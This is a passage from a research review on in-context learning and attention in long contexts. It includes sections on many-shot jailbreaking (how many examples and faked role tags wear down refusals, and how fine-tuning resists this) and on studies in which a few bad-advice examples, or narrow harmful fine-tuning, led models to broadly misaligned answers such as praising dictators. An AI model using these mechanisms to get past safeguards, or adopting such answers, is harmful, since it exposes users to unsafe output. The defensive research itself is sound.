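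However, sorting the examples so that those with the same label were grouped together lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token version of Llama-2 by 25.7 points on Clinic-150 with 1,169 examples. With few examples, sorting made little difference because most labels appeared only once or twice.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the vectors of an example become more useful when its tokens can attend to nearby examples with other labels. In a list sorted by label, nearly all of an example's neighbours share its label. Another possible cause is that the examples closest to the question all have the same label, which could make the model more likely to answer with that label. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but shuffling the examples is easy and avoids the problem in either case.

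A second experiment supports the idea that nearby examples matter most. Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50 and restricted which blocks each example could attend to, but the question could still attend to all 500 examples.

| Blocks that each example could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier blocks (normal attention) | 80.0% |
| Only its own | 18.7% |
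| Its own and the one before | 51.2% |
| Its own and the first in the prompt | 62.2% |
| Its own, the first and the two before | 77.5% |

The first block matters because it contains the attention sink. When the examples could attend to the sink and two neighbouring blocks, attending to the rest of the prompt as well made little difference. The model therefore seems to find relevant examples when it reaches the question, rather than build up a complex rule step by step as it processes the list.

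### Duplicates and distinct examples

*From Compression to Expression* (2025) extended a prompt with either new examples or copies of its existing ones. New examples raised accuracy, while copies left it largely unchanged, which suggests that the gains do not come from length or repetition alone. The paper also measured how compactly the model represents the task internally, and this improved only with new examples.

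Copies of an example also affect the model, but differently from distinct examples. Yan and colleagues point out that distinct examples repeat the prompt's layout while the questions and answers change, whereas copies repeat the questions and answers too. Self-reinforcement then makes the model more likely to repeat those particular answers. This helps if the next question is one of the copied ones, but the copies give the model no new information about any other question.

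Duplicates could help for a separate reason. The causal mask prevents the first example in a prompt from attending to any of the others, so *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes placing copies of all the examples except the first at the front. Three examples in the order 1, 2, 3 become 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and each example in the final group can then attend to the other two. This resembles giving the model the whole prompt twice, and the benefit comes from what the examples can attend to, not from their number. The method would nearly double the length of a thousand-shot prompt, where most examples can already attend to many others.

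### Majority-label bias

How often each answer appears in a set of examples can by itself influence a model. Majority-label bias is the tendency to choose the most common label among the examples, even when the question points to another.

Suppose a prompt contains 100 film reviews, 80 labelled positive and 20 negative, and the text of a new review favours "negative" by 2 to 1. If the model uses the examples to estimate how common each label is, it starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "positive". Multiplying these by 1/2 gives 2 to 1, so it answers "positive" with a probability of 67%. With 50 examples of each label, that probability would be 33%, and the more likely answer would be "negative".

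If 80 of the 100 example reviews in a prompt are labeled "positive", a model may infer that a new review is probably positive too. This inference is sound if new reviews are positive four times out of five, but it causes errors if the prompt's author just had more positive examples at hand. Copying can push the model in the same direction without any inference. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the labels of all 100 examples, 80% of it falls on "positive". Adding more examples in the same proportions, such as 800 positive out of 1,000, doesn't remove the bias.

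The usual remedy for majority-label bias is to include each label equally often. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tested up to 32 examples with images, balanced the labels wherever possible so that a shift towards the more common answer wouldn't be mistaken for learning. But balancing doesn't prevent the drop in accuracy caused by grouping examples. Sorting the Clinic-150 examples left the number of each label unchanged, so majority-label bias can't explain the drop there.

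### A power law for surprise

Accuracy on classification tasks rises and levels off, but it is a coarse measure when a behaviour starts out very unlikely. Researchers therefore often measure how much surprise the model assigns to a demonstrated behaviour, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that this surprise falls with the number of examples n along a power law:

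L(n) = C × n⁻ᵃ

*C* is the surprise after one example, in nats, and *a* determines how fast the surprise falls. The probability of the behaviour is e^(−L(n)).

In a harmless example, a prompt shows n questions with rhyming answers. For three made-up cases, the table gives the probability that the next answer also rhymes.

| Examples | C = 4, a = 0.5 | C = 4, a = 0.1 | C = 8, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
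| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 28% | 4% | 8% |
| 100 | 67% | 8% | 45% |
| 400 | 82% | 11% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 13% | 78% |

In the first two cases, the model is equally unlikely to rhyme after one example, but after 100 examples the probability of rhyming is 67% in the first case and 8% in the second. A test with only one or two examples could not show this difference.

Doubling C has a much weaker effect than it first appears. It makes the habit about 55 times less likely after one example, yet with a = 0.5 the model needs only four times as many examples to reach any given probability. We can see this by setting the two surprises equal:

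2C × m⁻ᵃ = C × n⁻ᵃ, so m = 2^(1/a) × n

The factor is 2² = 4 when a = 0.5 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when a = 0.1, so the same change in C gives far more protection when a is small.

Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, log L = log C − a log n. Training that raises C moves the whole line up, changing its intercept, while training that lowers a makes the line flatter, changing its slope. If only the intercept changes, a longer prompt can offset the change.

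The law describes averages and can't hold at every length. It doesn't apply to a prompt with no examples, where n⁻ᵃ is undefined. Researchers often add a constant because the surprise may stop falling before it reaches zero.

### Examples as evidence

The power law describes the curve but not its cause. One explanation is that the examples are evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. In most conversations the assistant writes ordinary prose, and in a few it always rhymes. After several rhyming answers, the conversation is more likely to be the second kind, so another rhyme is also more likely.

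Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. In their simplified version, there are two kinds of text, and the probability that the next example shows the behaviour is

p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the two kinds of text, before any examples. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the behaviour in each kind. K measures how much the model learns from one example.

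Suppose that 1% of texts come from a rhyming assistant, which rhymes 90% of the time, and the rest come from an ordinary one, which rhymes 1% of the time. If K = 0.1, the probability of a rhyme is 2% with no examples, 9% after 5, 43% after 10 and 89% after 20. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near 90%. An ideal reasoner would have K = 1 and reach 89% after just two examples, because the rhyming assistant is 90 times as likely to rhyme as the ordinary one.

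The formula also gives a reason lowering the prior offers limited protection. If training made rhyming assistants a hundred times rarer, from 1% to 0.01%, the model in this example would need only about 10 more rhyming answers to reach the same probability. Each example multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a small number of examples can cancel a large change in the prior.

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian formula on small models trained on artificial text from five sources. The sources were equally common, so the fitted priors should have been equal, and they roughly were. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error (0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law).

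Arora and colleagues then fitted the same laws to seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163 and the power law 0.168, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. They conclude that the Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how models behave, but don't claim to have proved it. That caution seems right, because a curve that several laws fit equally well can't show which process produced it.

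The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions had lower fitted priors for behaviours that its training discouraged than the version without that training. With enough examples, though, both versions treated the demonstrated behaviour as almost certainly the right pattern to continue. Ordinary instruction training therefore seems to change where the curve starts more than how the model responds to examples.

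### Other explanations of in-context learning

Some researchers think attention layers do something close to training on the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) compared in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training. Deutch and colleagues (2024) argue against this comparison. Hendel and colleagues (2023) propose instead that the model compresses the examples into a single vector that represents the task. A simpler explanation is that induction heads copy from the examples.

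The block experiment by Bertsch and colleagues favours explanations in which the model finds relevant examples. With 77 kinds of bank query, a larger prompt is more likely to contain a query similar to the new one, and the model can use that example's label. This explains why choosing similar examples helped so much in short prompts and so little in long ones. Finding relevant examples explains rhyming less well, because the topics of the earlier questions don't matter and each rhyming answer supports the same conclusion, that answers should rhyme.

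Some of these explanations can be true together. The Bayesian formula describes how the output depends on the number of examples, while attention, copying and task vectors are possible ways for a network to produce that dependence.

Duplicates are harder for the Bayesian reading to explain. The formula counts every example as equally informative, so by itself it can't distinguish a hundred different examples from a hundred copies of one. A careful reasoner would give the copies almost no weight. The finding that copies leave accuracy unchanged is consistent with this, but Schuster and colleagues found that a second copy of a table shifted models' preferences by about 30 points, which is not. Models seem to update on examples in a roughly Bayesian way without reliably discounting evidence that isn't independent.

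### From tasks to traits

Examples can also change which character a model displays. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using traits that ranged from narcissism and moral nihilism to an interest in science or music. They used sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the trait was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. Each prompt showed 0 to 128 answers from someone with the trait and then asked a new question.

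The probability of an answer that fits the trait followed an S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues describe it with a version of the Bayesian formula in which evidence accumulates more and more slowly:

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b comes from the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose value. For example, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are −4 plus the square root of N. The probability is 2% with no examples, 12% after 4, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64.

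The formula separates a trait's prior from the effect of the examples. Bigelow and colleagues changed the prior independently using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to encourage or discourage a trait. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds. In the example above, adding 2 would reduce the number of examples needed for even odds from 16 to 4, and subtracting 2 would raise it to 36.

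The formula predicted the results well at steering strengths not used to fit it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five traits, and two other models of similar size had almost the same average. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that were likely from the start, such as an interest in science. The larger Llama-3.1-70B shifted after only a few examples, so models that learn more readily from examples may also take on a trait more readily.

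The same formula worked for a task that didn't involve a trait. In a test that Agarwal and colleagues had also used, the examples labeled financial news with the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, and the model had to learn the new meanings. This took substantially more examples than adopting a trait.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The formula has four adjustable numbers, which Bigelow and colleagues fitted separately for each model and trait. It also predicts averages over 100 prompts, not what a model does in any one conversation. Choosing "yes" or "no" is a narrow measure of character, too. A model that says it enjoys science after 50 examples may have picked up the pattern of answers and may otherwise behave as before.

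### Narrow examples and broad changes in conduct

If examples on one topic affected answers on others, that would be stronger evidence of a change in character. Researchers first found this effect in fine-tuning, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad conduct starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They named it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original case, in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

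In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a version that needs no training. They put eight examples of an assistant giving bad advice, either on finance or on extreme sports, before 64 questions that were mostly about other things. A second model judged which answers were coherent but clearly misaligned. For comparison, they also put the same advice in the prompt, word for word, as documents to consult.

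In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the examples produced misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often than the documents did for finance and 31.6 points more often for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Some of the 64 questions touched on money, risk or health, so Liu and colleagues also looked at the 35 that did not. On those, the finance examples still produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, against 1.1% for the documents. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer confirmed the difference.

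The effect depends heavily on the model. In Grok 4.1, the gap for finance was 10.9 points, but Liu and colleagues found no gap in several other leading and openly available models. The effect also depends on how the prompt presents the examples. The rate fell to zero when the prompt labeled the same question-and-answer pairs as negative examples or as other people's cases.

This fits the idea that examples act as evidence about who is speaking. A bad answer from the assistant suggests that the same careless character will give the next one, while a bad document is only weak evidence about the assistant. Eight examples were enough here, so such a shift doesn't require a long prompt. Liu and colleagues varied how the examples were presented but not how many there were, so their results can't show whether hundreds of examples would affect the models that resisted eight.

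Two papers on fine-tuning suggest how one character trait could spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before the harmful training. Removing these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model without the training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful training can also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Examples in a prompt could well activate existing directions, but they seem less likely to damage this ability because they don't change the model's parameters.

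### Training against unwanted examples

Many examples of an unwanted behaviour can weaken the refusals a model learned in training. Anil and colleagues found that further training raised the intercept of the power law but left the slope unchanged, so a long enough prompt would still overcome the training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*.

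They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a series of bad answers followed by a good one, and the training rewarded only the good answer. The rest were normal conversations and number puzzles, included so that the model would keep its ability to chat and learn from examples.

They also tested a second defence, in which software removes role tags from a user's message before the model processes it. Role tags mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so text written by a user can look like the assistant's earlier replies if it contains them. The tests of this defence used made-up tags in place of the real ones.

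The table shows the slope of the line on logarithmic scales. A negative slope means unwanted answers become more likely with more examples, and a positive slope means they become less likely.

| Test set | Original model, tags cleaned | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
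| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning therefore changed the slope as well as the intercept. In three of the four test sets, extra examples no longer made the unwanted answers more likely. In the first set they still did, but the slope was about half as steep. With cleaned tags, the intercepts hardly changed. They were 0.05, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.37 in the original model and 0.10, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.37 in the fine-tuned one.

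Ackerman and Panickssery also had two other language models judge the answers to the longest prompts. According to one judge, the original model answered appropriately 4% of the time on the insults test and 56–79% of the time on the harmful requests. After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 100% and 96–99%.

Cleaning the tags without fine-tuning raised the score to at least 99% on all three sets of harmful requests, but only to 27% on the insults. For the fine-tuned model, cleaning made little further difference to the judged answers, though it slightly lowered the probability of unwanted answers on three of the four sets. The model's small size may partly explain the success on harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it did not treat the made-up tags as a conversation, and they expect cleaning alone to help less in larger models.

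They think their fine-tuning succeeded where the earlier attempt failed because their training data included conversations with made-up tags. Without those conversations, the model did not generalise beyond its training examples. Their result is also compatible with Arora and colleagues' findings on ordinary instruction training. Training on short conversations can make a behaviour unlikely at the start, while training on long runs of bad examples can teach the model to give such examples less weight.

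The fine-tuned model kept most of its other abilities:

- **Unnecessary refusals** became less common on harmless requests that merely sound harmful, while the model still refused the harmful ones.
- **Learning from examples** was as good as before on a task that required the model to work out a rule from up to 64 examples.
- **General conversation** scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of answers over two turns, compared with 7.85 for the original. The difference was not significant.
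- **Long harmless conversations** got slightly worse. One judge preferred the original model's reply in 53% of comparisons on real user chats and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. Neither model wrote anything truly inappropriate, but the fine-tuned one explained less and used fewer lists.

The study's main weakness is that its prompts held at most 48 examples within 8,192 tokens, while Anil and colleagues had tested hundreds of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery project that where the slope stayed negative, the defence would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. Many current models accept several times that much text, so developers would need to repeat the experiment at full length, and on larger models, before relying on a flat slope.

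## Attention dilution in long contexts

A prompt with a thousand examples is very long, and length alone may lower accuracy. One likely cause is attention dilution, in which every added token takes some attention weight away from the relevant ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the number of added tokens and how much from their content.

### One relevant token among many

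Suppose a context has n tokens and only one is relevant. An attention head scores it d higher than the others, which all have the same score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so we can set the others to 0. The relevant token's weight is then

w = eᵈ / (eᵈ + n − 1)

The table shows this weight for d = 8 (eᵈ ≈ 2,981) and the value of d needed to keep the weight at one half.

| Tokens in the context | Weight when d = 8 | d needed for a weight of 0.5 |
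|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

If one token in a context of n tokens has an attention score d higher than the others, which all score the same, it gets half the attention weight when eᵈ = n − 1, or d = log(n − 1). Its score advantage therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the context length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

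Repetition can offset dilution. If the context contains m copies of the relevant token, their joint weight is

m eᵈ / (m eᵈ + n − m)

Ten copies among 100,000 tokens together get 0.23 of the attention weight, the same share as one copy among 10,000 tokens. This fits the earlier result that guard models missed fewer unsafe passages in long inputs when copies of the passage filled the rest of the input.

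Irrelevant text that resembles the relevant token dilutes attention far more than ordinary filler does. If the relevant token scores 8 and filler tokens score 0, another token that scores 8 takes as much weight as 2,981 filler tokens, and one that scores 6 takes as much as 403. A few similar tokens in a short context can therefore dilute attention as much as thousands of filler tokens. Variation in the filler's scores dilutes attention further, because softmax gives disproportionate weight to the high ones. If the filler's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the relevant token's weight among 1,000 tokens is about 0.29, compared with 0.75 when all filler scores 0.

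### The dispersion result

Vasylenko and colleagues prove a general version of this dispersion result, building on work by Veličković and colleagues and by Nakanishi. They use entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the attention weights, to measure how evenly a head spreads its attention. Entropy is highest, at log n, when all n weights are equal. They show that for softmax with a fixed temperature and bounded scores, H / log n approaches 1 as n grows, so the weights become almost evenly spread by this measure, however the scores are arranged.

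A short argument shows why. If all scores lie within a range of width R, no weight can exceed eᴿ/n. Then −log p is at least log n − R for every token, so

H / log n ≥ 1 − R / log n

and the right-hand side goes to 1.

Assuming bounded scores is reasonable for a trained model because normalisation inside the network limits the size of its vectors. But the bound is weak at realistic context lengths. With R = 8 and 100,000 tokens, it guarantees a value of only about 0.3, while the actual value in the example with one relevant token is 0.98, up from 0.33 at 1,000 tokens.

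The result also concerns attention weights, and a model can answer correctly even when a head puts little weight on the evidence. Other heads may still attend to it, or the values of the irrelevant tokens may average out to something that doesn't change the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether dilution lowers accuracy.

### The case against length

Du and colleagues argue that a longer context by itself hurts performance. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put filler between the two. Their four tasks were school mathematics, exam questions, short programs and a simple exercise in which the model gets the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. Llama-3.1-8B could recite nearly all of the exam problems in a long context but solved fewer of them than in a short one.

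Unrelated essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also filled the gap between the evidence and the question with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy on the addition exercise fell by 48%, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 30%. In another version, they put the spaces before the evidence, so the question directly followed it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

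In the strictest version of the experiment, the filler was masked so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but the hidden tokens still counted toward the position numbers. The table gives accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, change | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
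| Adding three variables | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Dilution can't explain losses that occur even when the filler is masked. Du and colleagues suggest that models handle some distances between tokens badly because those distances were rare in training.

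### The case against competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for retrieval. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. Liu kept the context length and the position of this sentence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was more sentences about secret codes, each naming one of 51 nouns at random.

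Neutral filler barely affected Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. It also barely affected three of the other models up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B lost some accuracy by 2,000. With competing filler, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. At 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers lowered the log-probability of the correct code by a median of 0.004 nats. Competing sentences lowered it by a median of 4.76 nats, which makes the correct code over 100 times less likely.

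Most of this loss came from direct contradictions. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, some competing sentences gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats, depending on the model. With at least one, it was 1.38 to 3.24 nats.

These contradictions weaken the argument because, as Liu describes the prompts, nothing in them marks one of the river's codes as correct, so even a perfect model could only guess. With one rival code, it would give each code a probability of one half and lose 0.69 nats. At 32,000 tokens, the contexts held about 50 rival codes on average, so a perfect model would lose about 3.9 nats, not much less than Qwen's 4.76. Most of the drop at that length therefore comes from the question having no determinate answer. With a single rival, however, Qwen lost 1.37 nats, more than the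 0.69 expected from guessing.

The sentences about other nouns are a better test of competition because they leave only one correct code. They did little harm, but every context of 4,000 tokens or more also contained a contradiction, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of these sentences alone at those lengths.

In each model, Liu also picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short context and measured how much attention weight they gave it in longer ones. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of context length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. But in contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, so the measure seems mainly to detect contradictions. Liu didn't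 change the attention weights directly, so the correlation doesn't establish that they affect the loss.

### Where the two studies conflict

Retrieval results are mostly consistent across the studies. Llama could recite its evidence after 30,000 tokens of essays, and Qwen could find the code among 32,000 tokens of neutral text. The studies differ on what masking measures. Liu repeated the masking experiment on exam questions and found a similar loss, 11 to 18 points in two models at 30,000 masked tokens. But masking also lowered accuracy on the retrieval task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen's accuracy was 96% to 99% with visible neutral filler and 48% to 54% with the same filler masked.

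If masking the filler harms performance more than showing it, masking is a poor way to measure the effect of length. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and the model never encountered such gaps in training. Du and colleagues also found a larger drop with masking, with Llama losing 50 points on programming when the filler was masked but only 19.4 when it consisted of visible spaces.

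Spaces aren't a neutral filler either. On exam questions at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces. Thousands of consecutive spaces are unusual input, and a run of identical tokens can have effects of its own, as earlier sections described. Putting the spaces before the evidence avoids a gap between the evidence and the question, but the spaces themselves could still affect the score.

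The larger commercial models lost less when the context was padded with spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on exam questions. Du and colleagues also report large losses for a Claude model, but their table lists identical figures for it on two tasks, so those numbers are doubtful.

The essays are now the best evidence that long input hurts reasoning, but they may contain distracting material. To settle the question, someone would need to test reasoning with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and Liu's version of that test stopped at 4,096. For now, length seems to do little harm when a model only has to look something up word for word, and how much it harms reasoning is uncertain.

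### Looser matches and distractors

Liu's question ends with "The secret code of the river is", which is almost the whole evidence sentence, so a model can find the code by copying, as an induction head does. Chroma tested a harder kind of lookup on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It hid a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers, using eight input lengths and eleven positions, and asked a question about it. The hidden sentences varied in how closely they resembled the question.

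Accuracy fell as inputs got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question. The better models did well on these less similar pairs in short inputs, so the questions weren't too hard in themselves. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

The dilution formula suggests a reason, since a looser match probably gets a smaller score advantage. With d = 8, the relevant token's weight falls to one half at about 3,000 tokens, but with d = 6 it does so at about 400. This is only an interpretation, because Chroma didn't measure attention.

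Chroma also added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the distractors gave advice from a professor or a high school classmate. Because the question still had one correct answer, this is fairer evidence of competition than Liu's contradictions. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the context got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

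General topic similarity had a less consistent effect. In the essays, models were better at finding sentences about research papers than sentences about writing, which blended in. In the papers, the topic made hardly any difference. Newer models have replaced all the models in this test, but its main finding, that length and competition can worsen each other's effects, is useful for interpreting the dispute.

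### A million tokens of documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a whole collection of documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, 43.8% from 2,500 and 0.2% from 10,000. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000.

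Inside the small model, they examined six heads in the layer where it settles on the first digit of its answer. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the typical weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018. The odds of that document against all the others fell by 7.94 nats:

log-odds drop = log 20 + relative score drop = 3.00 + 4.94 nats

The first term is the dilution described by the simple formula, since there are 20 times as many documents. If only the number of documents had changed, the weight would still have been about 0.20. The larger second term means the right document's score fell relative to the others.

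The relative score probably fell because of how earlier layers changed the query's vector. A document's tokens could attend only to that document, so its keys barely depended on the rest of the collection. The query, however, had attended to every document in those earlier layers. If it picked up content from the wrong ones, it would match the right document less well in later layers. Dilution may therefore build up from layer to layer, which the formula for a single head leaves out.

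The combined output of all the heads in this layer shrank by only about a third, but the share coming from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as content from wrong documents replaced it. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in this layer still gave the right document the highest score for 33% of queries, though only 18.8% of answers were correct. The highest score is not enough to produce a correct answer if thousands of other documents together hold most of the weight.

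But the larger collections were also harder for reasons unrelated to attention. For each of 400 queries, the full collection contained the right document and 24 similar but wrong ones. The smallest collection kept all 400 right documents and only 100 others, so for most queries it contained none of the similar documents. This kind of dilution can't affect a standard retriever, which compares the query with each document separately, yet its score also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The added similar documents therefore explain much of the loss, and reading everything in one context explains the rest of the language model's fall to 0.2%.

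### Search agents that give up

An agent that searches the web fills its context with pages it has read and failed attempts. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four large open models with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three search benchmarks. In long runs, the models often stopped well before the window was full, either stating that they couldn't find the answer or giving a wrong answer marked as uncertain. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs in one of these two ways, and Qwen3.5-397B 53.4%.

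Hard queries lead to both longer searches and more failures, so length might not cause the failures. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran each query five times and found that even on queries the model usually solved, giving up or guessing was common among the failed runs. They also measured the share of steps that made no progress. Failures were more common in runs with a higher share, even when the runs were of similar length, and in longer runs, even when the share was similar. These are correlations, but they suggest that the accumulated unproductive steps matter as well as the number of tokens.

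Asking the model to keep searching barely helped. With up to two such prompts, the rate on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen. The failed attempts were still in the context, where they could act like examples in a many-shot prompt, as evidence that this search does not succeed. Xia and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### Scaling scores with length

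If the score advantage has to grow with log n, the most direct fix is to scale the scores by log n. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax multiplies every score by s × log n before softmax, where s is a number the model learns.

1. An advantage of Δ becomes s × Δ × log n.
2. Its exponential is n raised to the power sΔ, so the weight on the relevant token is about 1 / (1 + n^(1−sΔ)).
3. If sΔ is greater than 1, the weight rises with length. If it is less than 1, the weight still falls, but more slowly than with an unscaled score.

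With s = 0.43, a common starting value, the dividing line is Δ = 2.33. When the context grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, the weight on a token with Δ = 3 rises from 0.88 to 0.97, while the weight on a token with Δ = 2 falls from 0.28 to 0.17. The dispersion result does not apply to this method because the range of scores is no longer fixed.

Scaling the attention scores doesn't help when an irrelevant token scores higher than the relevant one, because it widens that gap. In tests by Gollapudi and colleagues with 10,000 documents, scaling raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. The weight on the right document rose elevenfold but stayed below 0.02, because the scores of the other documents rose even more. Adding a learned attention sink instead, which lets a head withhold some of its weight, raised accuracy only to 2.5%.

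### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every token some weight. Sparse attention gives most of them none. Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with α-entmax, which subtracts a threshold and sets anything below it to zero:

weight = max(0, (α − 1) × score − τ)^(1/(α−1))

The threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. With α = 2, each token's weight is its score minus the threshold, or zero if its score is below the threshold. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a million tokens with scores below 1.25 would not change these weights. A token with a score above 1.25 would still take some weight from the others, so the method protects against low-scoring filler much better than against other high-scoring tokens.

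They then combined entmax with a length-dependent scaling that each head learns. To compare the methods, they trained models with 420 million parameters on contexts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether the models could find a short fact in longer inputs. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Attention method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Harder version, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
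| Softmax | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Softmax with log n scaling | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
| Entmax | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 25.4% |

Entmax alone did barely better than softmax at 16,000 tokens. The gains came from scaling, both alone and combined with sparsity. Scores on short standard tests were about the same for all four.

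The best method also depended on the task. When recalling paired items, small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy on sequences 1,024 times as long using entmax with learned scaling, compared with 3.0% using softmax. Log n scaling did better on copying, and every method failed on sorting at eight times the training length. With a simpler rule that kept only the 32 highest-scoring tokens, accuracy on the recall task fell to 6.2% at four times the training length, so a fixed number of tokens can be too few.

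These methods change how attention works, so developers have to train the model with them. Scoring every token also takes a lot of computation in long contexts, so newer methods choose whole blocks of text first. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

1. The model divides the context into blocks and computes one summary vector for each from its keys.
2. Each new token compares its query with these summaries. Entmax gives most blocks a weight of zero, and the number that remain varies with the query.
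3. The model applies softmax to the tokens in the remaining blocks, with a bonus for blocks that scored well in step 2.

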